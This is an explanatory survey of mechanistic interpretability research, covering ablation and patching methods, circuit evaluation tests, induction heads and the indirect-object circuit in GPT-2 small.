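# Capabilities of neural networks that have been explained mechanistically from input to output, and what made them tractable

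## What it means to explain a behaviour from input to output

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but the training itself sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights. The trained network may add numbers or write verse, but nobody wrote down its method for doing so. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering that method to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

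*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Most results in the field fall well short of this standard. But researchers have traced most of the route from input to output for a few behaviours, including copying repeated text, choosing the right name in a sentence, modular addition, planning a rhyme and deciding when to break a line. A full end-to-end explanation would account for every step.

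### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all of these cases involve transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*; treating it as one token keeps the example simple. Each token then receives a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds of entries long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only ever add to it, the stream at the end of the network is a plain sum:

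final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads at that position + outputs of all MLPs at that position

One last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector at "in" into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and "Rome" is the model's top prediction if its logit is the highest. Each run yields one new token, so generating longer text requires appending that token and running the model again.

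At the start, the vector at "in" holds nothing about the Colosseum. Attention heads close that gap by moving information between token positions. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. Leaving aside a scaling constant, a head computes

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_i · W_QK x_j)

output at position i = sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j

where j runs over position i and the positions before it. The QK matrix, W_QK, therefore settles where the head looks, and the OV matrix, W_OV, settles what it copies from there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stressed that the two operations are separable, so that a researcher can study each on its own. In the example, a suitable QK matrix would give "in" a high score for landmarks, and the OV matrix would pass along the landmark's city and leave out, say, its age.

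The MLPs work within a single position. An MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. It typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention usually routes information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. For example, MLPs at "Colosseum" would add the information that the building is in Rome, and a later head would carry it to "in". This is only a sketch of the kind of account researchers look for, and factual recall has proved hard to explain in full.

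### Circuits and their units

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The whole model can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The circuit is a smaller graph inside it. For the Colosseum prompt, the circuit might contain two MLPs, one attention head and the paths joining them.

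The nodes can be smaller than whole heads or MLPs, down to single neurons. But researchers long thought that reading neurons one by one was not enough, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or units in the network's activity that stand for a recognisable property. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept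 the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the belief that neurons make poor units for circuits.

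### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a component belongs in a circuit, researchers interfere with it and measure what happens to the output. They usually measure the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because components add to the residual stream, so to a good approximation they also add fixed amounts to the logit difference. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both cities' logits equally, such as a component that promotes place names in general.

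Ablation means switching a component off. Suppose the intact model gives "Rome" a logit of 15 and "Paris" a logit of 11, a difference of 4. If a researcher ablates one attention head, reruns the prompt and gets logits of 12 and 10.5, the difference has dropped to 1.5, so the head evidently matters for the choice of Rome over Paris.

The result of ablating a head depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but this value is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the head's usual average. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The information that survives depends on those prompts. For example, an average over many sentences about landmarks would preserve the information that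 a city comes next but remove the information about which city.

However, ablation is imprecise. The model's activity on "The Colosseum is in" also reflects the language of the sentence and the fact that it states a location, and removing a component may disturb either. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart from the Louvre prompt.

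Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit is +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. Copying the residual stream at "Louvre", from some middle layer, into the same layer at "Colosseum" changes the difference on the Colosseum prompt from +4 to −3. This one vector accounts for 7 of the 8 logits that separate the two runs, so at that layer it holds most of what distinguishes the landmarks. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate a real swap in their browser tool, where copying one vector from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's prediction from Rome to Paris.

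The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect, because patching does not reveal components that behave the same way on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model keeps track of language, while changing "the city of" to "the country of" would locate the choice of attribute.

The direction of the swap also matters. If a Louvre activation destroys the answer "Rome" in the Colosseum run, the original activation was necessary for that answer. If a Colosseum activation produces "Rome" in the Louvre run, that activation was sufficient. A component is necessary but not sufficient when the answer needs two components together, so corrupting either one breaks the behaviour but restoring only one does not bring it back. A component is sufficient but not necessary when either of two is enough, so restoring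 either one brings the behaviour back but corrupting only one has no effect.

This second kind of redundancy occurs in real models. Some attention heads contribute little until another head is disabled, and then replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads replaced about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, a head that normally adds 3 logits would appear to add only 0.9 when ablated.

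### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers can test a candidate circuit C by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well C performs alone. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of this kind while studying how the language model GPT-2 small chooses the right name in a sentence. Let M be the whole model, and let F(C) be the mean logit difference over many prompts when only C is left running.

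Faithfulness asks whether the circuit on its own performs like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

That requirement is natural but weak. A model could have two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so that it can do the task if either circuit works. If the logit difference is 4 when at least one circuit runs and 0 when neither does, then F(M) = F(C₁) = 4. C₁ passes the faithfulness test perfectly, even though an explanation that mentions only C₁ misses half of the mechanism.

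Completeness is the test that exposes the omission. It asks that circuit and model still agree after the same parts have gone from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

In the example, let K be all of C₁. The circuit without K is empty and scores 0, while the model without K still contains C₂ and scores 4. This gap is as large as the behaviour, so C₁ is badly incomplete.

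A circuit with 20 nodes has more than a million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample of them, such as random subsets, groups of similar heads, or subsets that a search algorithm picks to make the gap large. Arora and colleagues use a measure, also called completeness, that needs less computation. They remove the entire circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is left. Apart from a rescaling, this is the single case in which K equals C. It detects the missing C₂ in the example, but it gives less information about what happens when only part of the circuit fails. Their scale is also different, with a perfect circuit having a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so readers cannot compare figures from different papers without checking the definitions.

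A circuit could pass both tests by including nearly everything, and minimality guards against that. Every node v in the circuit must make a difference in at least one situation:

for each v in C there should be some subset K of C, not containing v, for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

The subset K accounts for redundancy. Suppose C now contains both C₁ and C₂, and v is an essential node of C₁. Removing v alone doesn't change the score, because C₂ still does the task. If C₂ is also removed, removing v lowers the score from 4 to 0, which proves that v has a role.

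All three tests can fail to detect that a circuit is missing components, because some heads consistently push against the correct answer. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 8 logits in total and its opposing heads subtract 4, for a difference of 4. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the opposing heads also scores 4. It looks perfectly faithful, and if the contributions add up, it also looks complete, because the missing parts always cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda call how to treat such negative components an unsolved problem. In practice, few circuits come close to a perfect score. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

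### Four levels of explanation

A high score on these tests shows that researchers have found the right components, but not what those components compute. Explanations therefore differ in depth as well as coverage, and four levels are useful for comparing them.

At level one, researchers know which parts of the network matter. They can learn this from ablation and patching without knowing how the parts work. For the Colosseum prompt, a level-one account would list certain MLPs and a certain head, and researchers could predict from it that damaging them harms the answer.

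Level two adds a description of what each part does. For example, an MLP supplies the city of a landmark, and an attention head carries the city to the end of the sentence. The evidence comes from the positions a head attends to and from experiments that vary one property of the prompt at a time. Such a description may hold only for the prompts that researchers tried. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that patching results don't show how a model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

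To reach level three, researchers must show how the weights produce the behaviour. In the simplest transformers, they can multiply a head's QK and OV matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices, then read off which tokens the head attends to and which outputs it promotes as a result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did this for transformers with a single layer of attention and no MLPs, and concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained in these models. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each resulting matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so the explanation can be complete and still be too large for anyone to grasp.

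Level four is a proved bound on what the account misses, which covers all the inputs in the proof's scope, not just a sample as in an experiment. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

Better explanations give tighter guarantees, as *Evaluating Explanations* reports. Running the model on every possible input would also establish its accuracy, but this soon takes too much computation, and a good explanation makes the proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was patternless error. A proof has to use the worst case for each small unexplained remainder in the weights, and these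 worst cases compound. The transformers had one layer and no MLPs, so level four has so far been a standard for toy models.

Each case below falls somewhere on this scale. Some fall at more than one point, because researchers may have derived one attention head's behaviour from its weights while knowing only that a neighbouring MLP matters.

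## Copying repeated text: induction heads

When a phrase occurs twice in a text, a language model usually predicts it much better the second time. Much of this ability comes from a simple rule: if token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, predict B. The attention heads that carry out this rule are called induction heads. In very small models, researchers have worked out from the weights how these heads operate.

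### How two heads copy a token

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after a second "D" and "urs". Here A is "urs" and B is "ley". The model completes the name in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "ley" attends to the token just before it. It adds a vector to the residual stream at "ley" that encodes "the preceding token is 'urs'".
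2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "urs" compares the current token with these records at all earlier positions. The record at "ley" matches, so the head attends to "ley".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the identity of "ley" to the end of the text, which raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

If nothing matches, the head attends to the very first token of the text and has little effect.

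A single layer of ordinary attention can't do this. An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector at "ley" holds no information about the token before it.

The algebra shows where the two heads connect. Let e_A and e_B be the starting vectors of "urs" and "ley", and let P be the previous-token head's OV matrix. Leaving aside all other heads, the residual stream at "ley" after the first layer is e_B + P e_A. The induction head at the second "urs" therefore gives "ley" the score

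e_A · W_QK (e_B + P e_A) = e_A · W_QK e_B + e_A · W_QK P e_A

The term e_A · W_QK e_B compares "urs" with "ley" itself, which doesn't help find a repeat. The term e_A · W_QK P e_A compares "urs" with the token before "ley", which is the comparison induction needs. In an attention score, the current position supplies a query and each candidate position supplies a key. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head through its keys.

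For the rule to work with any pair of tokens, two large matrices must have the right form:

match(s, t) = e_s · W_QK P e_t

copy(t, s) = u_t · W_OV e_s

The entry match(s, t) is how strongly the head attends to a position just after t when the current token is s. The entry copy(t, s) is how much attending to s raises the logit of t, where u_t is the unembedding row for t. Both matrices should have large entries where s and t are the same token.

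Because these matrices have billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the copying matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in the two-layer model all the induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong link to the previous-token head, but a link can be strong without being positive, so the theory could have failed this test.

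Positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. For example, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its second token lowers its own logit by 1. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

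This is a level-three explanation of the main path through the two heads, but not of the whole circuit, even in that model. After publication, the researchers found a bug in their code, and the corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### How much the simple account explains

The eigenvalues do not measure how much of the induction heads' benefit comes through this path. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured that in 2022 with the method described in *Causal Scrubbing*. Any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that certain activations don't matter, so researchers replace those activations with ones from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. Unlike ordinary ablation, causal scrubbing can also test which of a head's inputs matter.

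*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studied another two-layer model without MLPs, which had two induction heads. The paper measured the model's loss, or prediction error, only after tokens where copying tends to help. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The heads therefore reduce the loss by 0.053, and a hypothesis scores well if scrubbing preserves most of that reduction.

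The simple account makes three claims about an induction head. Its queries depend only on the current token, its keys only on the previous-token head's record, and its values (the vectors it copies) only on the attended token. When the researchers scrubbed everything else, the model recovered just 35% of the difference, for a loss of about 0.194. They then refined the account in four stages:

| Hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
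| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Lets four first-layer heads run unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that freedom with a specific claim about three of them | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The errors roughly multiply. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, close to the measured 35%, so three claims that each look tolerable together make a poor explanation.

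The largest gap was in the queries. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which predictably changes its representation before the induction heads receive it. The induction heads also seem to use more than one token of context, so a match on both "D" and "urs" may count for more than a match on "urs" alone. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies have the same starting vector, so these heads produce nearly the same output as if they attended only to the current token. The final hypothesis includes this approximation and recovers 86%. Letting the heads run freely recovered 91%, but it explains less about what they do.

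The previous-token mechanism is real, but this model also relied a good deal on other mechanisms. The researchers acknowledged that even their refined hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a human, although the model had only 16 attention heads.

### Induction heads and learning from context

Models generally predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because they have more context to draw on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues called this improvement in-context learning, and proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most of it. They studied 34 transformers during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because MLPs made the mechanism too hard to read from the weights.

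"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats, the unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve has a visible bump there. Models with a single layer showed none of these changes.

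To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key. This gives even a one-layer model what it otherwise lacks for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, ablations suggested that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

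The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models. Their evidence that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in these models was correlational, and they rated it "medium". They found suggestive examples in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that matched repeated random tokens also attended to the corresponding words when a passage reappeared in another language. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same abstract pattern as the current line. But the researchers warned that larger models might have the capacity for other combinations of heads, which together could matter more than induction heads.

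In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model must complete a new one. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads whose outputs encode the task itself. Researchers can average those outputs over many prompts to get a function vector. When they add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often does the task anyway. In the model GPT-J, some but not all of these heads were induction heads.

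*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads, and in seven of the models none were. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, which had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they ablated random heads. Accuracy dropped sharply when they ablated function-vector heads but spared the induction heads.

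This contradicts Olsson and colleagues less than it seems to, mainly because the two studies measured different things. On the 500th-versus-50th-token measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Induction heads help a model predict text that resembles what came before, which is a different skill from inferring a task from ten examples.

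Induction may still help few-shot learning to develop. In the Pythia models, a family whose training checkpoints are public, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether the converted heads do several jobs at once, which would lower their induction scores. Nobody has settled this by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

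### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The rule "A, B … A, so predict B" works one token at a time. This is awkward for tasks such as translation, where a word may have two tokens in one language and four in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found a second group of heads that copy whole words.

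They searched for concept induction heads using prompts that repeat a word such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output at the position just before the repeated word and measured the effect on the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that already promotes the second token there probably carries information about the whole word. Concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the upcoming word, whereas ordinary token induction heads attend to its first.

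Ablation separated the two groups clearly in three of the models. Without the token heads, the models could no longer copy nonsense sequences, but they could still translate lists of words. Ablating the concept heads made them worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect verbatim copying. In the fourth model, a Pythia model, ablating the token heads gave less clear results. The models could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because each group of heads was enough on its own. A faithfulness test on a single circuit would miss this kind of redundancy.

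Feucht and colleagues also ablated 32 token heads and then asked models to copy full passages. The models began to paraphrase. Llama-3-8b, for example, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension. In another experiment, they patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, and Llama-2-7b gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the meaning.

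These experiments give a level-two explanation. They show what information the heads carry and where they attend, but not how the weights produce a representation of "waxwing" that works across languages. Producing it probably involves the earlier MLPs, which the two-layer models didn't have.

### Is there one copying circuit?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a pure copying task to test whether a careful search always finds the same components and connections, as papers often imply by referring to "the induction circuit". Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control.

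They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests a model's connections (edges) one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. They ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had only 37% of their combined edges in common. Circuits from two searches within the same band had only 38% in common, so most of the variation came from the search itself. The low overlap between bands is therefore not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

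The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. Edges found for only one band improved performance on the other bands almost as much as on that band. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between frequency bands and found them interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models.

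In the largest model, however, circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rare words, while circuits found with rare words scored 92% on common ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the circuits' size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, which supports their explanation.

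How researchers score a circuit can hide all this. Suppose ACDC selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. A strict evaluation keeps only that edge, but a common looser one keeps all 50 because the head is in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser method inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore appear to work mainly because of edges outside it.

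In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in a sentence, a task for which the model reuses induction heads. They penalised each new search for choosing edges that an earlier one had found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, solved the task perfectly with everything else set to zero, yet they shared only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues also found a working circuit of three edges, and for each of those edges the search could find another good circuit without it.

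It's less clear that the intact model uses both large circuits as independent alternatives. Removing the first leaves over 90% of the second in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either the few shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. An optimiser choosing from some 32,000 edges may find subgraphs that can do a task but don't show how the model normally does it.

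Méloux and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate, which avoided the uncertainties of a search. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's group trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network.

These results mainly cast doubt on the wiring diagram. A single search finds only one of many lists of edges that would pass the same tests, so a difference between two lists is not evidence of two mechanisms. Edges that recur across repeated searches are a better guide to the mechanism.

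The evidence for the copying algorithm is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any one list. It includes the weights of small models and the behaviour of heads on random tokens. In the Pythia circuits, the edges common to all five conditions also contained 85–100% of the mechanism in which previous-token heads feed induction heads. But those edges alone recovered only 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy, and the share fell as models grew. As in Redwood's two-layer model, the standard mechanism was present but relied on other heads.

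Different models may use different algorithms to copy repeated text. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 can also copy without a previous-token head. In this algorithm, an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies the first A's position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, which is B.

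## Choosing the right name: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The induction rule doesn't help with every sentence that repeats a word. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the last token is "to". The earlier "to" was followed by "the", so the rule would predict "the" again. The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. To predict it, a model must identify which of the two names belongs there.

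Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and it has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The circuit the researchers found contains 26 of those heads. By 2024 it was the most studied circuit in any language model, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), so researchers know its weaknesses unusually well.

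### Choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. Some prompts mention the indirect object first, as above, and others the subject ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

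Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested the same model on the same task and reported an accuracy of only 79.7%. Their prompts were somewhat different, but the gap is mainly due to stricter scoring, which required the first word the model generated to be the right name. GPT-2 small can rank "Mary" above "John" and still continue with "the" or "her", which is a success under the original measure but a failure under theirs. This could happen often in the original data, where the model gave the right name an average probability of just 49%.

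Most of the failures in the 2026 test were on prompts in which someone gave "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected a feature that responds to cryptographic keys, because it was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. But when they removed it, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The cause is still unknown, though "gave the keys to" may simply be followed by "the" more often than by a name.

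The circuit explains only how the model chooses between the two names, not why it produces a name at all. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This average still contains the information that a name comes next.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model does the task in three steps:

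1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, they started at the output and worked backwards. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it can't show which route an effect took. The researchers therefore introduced path patching, which changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's queries. It takes four runs of the model:

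1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names and save those activations too.
3. Run the original prompt again, but take the sending head's output from the second run and hold every other head at its original output. Save what the receiver gets.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything after it respond normally.

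If the logit difference falls sharply, the route carries information that the model needs to choose the right name. Routes through MLPs count as direct because the method recomputes the MLPs and freezes only the heads.

**Name movers.** With the logits as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had a large positive effect. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.) At the final "to", these heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59. To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For these heads, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

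**S-inhibition heads.** To explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the researchers patched routes into the name movers' queries and found that four heads mattered: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John". Without their normal signal, the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called the four S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

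These heads send two signals. The token signal identifies the name to avoid, and the position signal identifies the place to avoid, whatever name is there. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts and measured the logit difference:

| Name in the token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
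| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here position is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and token is 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When both are wrong, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The position seems to be relative, because signals from sentences with a longer opening worked just as well.

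**Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.** The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from something that earlier heads wrote at the second "John". Path patching into their values identified two groups of these earlier heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" straight to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, "went", and rely on previous-token heads to find it. An induction head's output would normally promote "went" as the next word, but here later heads use it as a signal of where the first "John" is.

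The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts with altered positions. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These two groups of heads are therefore the source of the position signal but not of the token signal.

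The full circuit has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" | first "John" | lets induction heads find the match |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | word after first "John" | same, by another route |
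| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | replaces missing name movers |

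Each head counts only at the positions where it plays its role, and together these make up 1.1% of the model's head–position pairs.

Most of this is a level-two explanation. The researchers learned what the heads do by examining attention patterns and swapping activations. The test of the name movers' OV matrices comes closer to level three, but there is no comparable analysis of how the duplicate-token heads encode a position or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

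### What the circuit leaves out

Ablating every head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so by this measure the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour. All the MLPs kept running in this test, although the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

The MLPs clearly affect performance on the task. Removing the first MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task with any one of the later MLPs removed, but removing all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

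Unexpectedly, the logit difference fell by only 5% when the researchers ablated all three name movers. Backup heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name to the output. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effects. Four of these closely resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two favour the subject.

The completeness test gave mixed results. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, from both the circuit and the model, the two had similar logit differences. But a greedy search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, which made it hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

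A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, scored better on faithfulness, partly because it omits two heads that lower the score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The random and class-by-class removals showed that it was less complete than the 26-head circuit, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Copy suppression and self-repair

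Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers push against the right answer because this makes the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise explanation, based on studying head 10.7 on ordinary text instead of only on this task.

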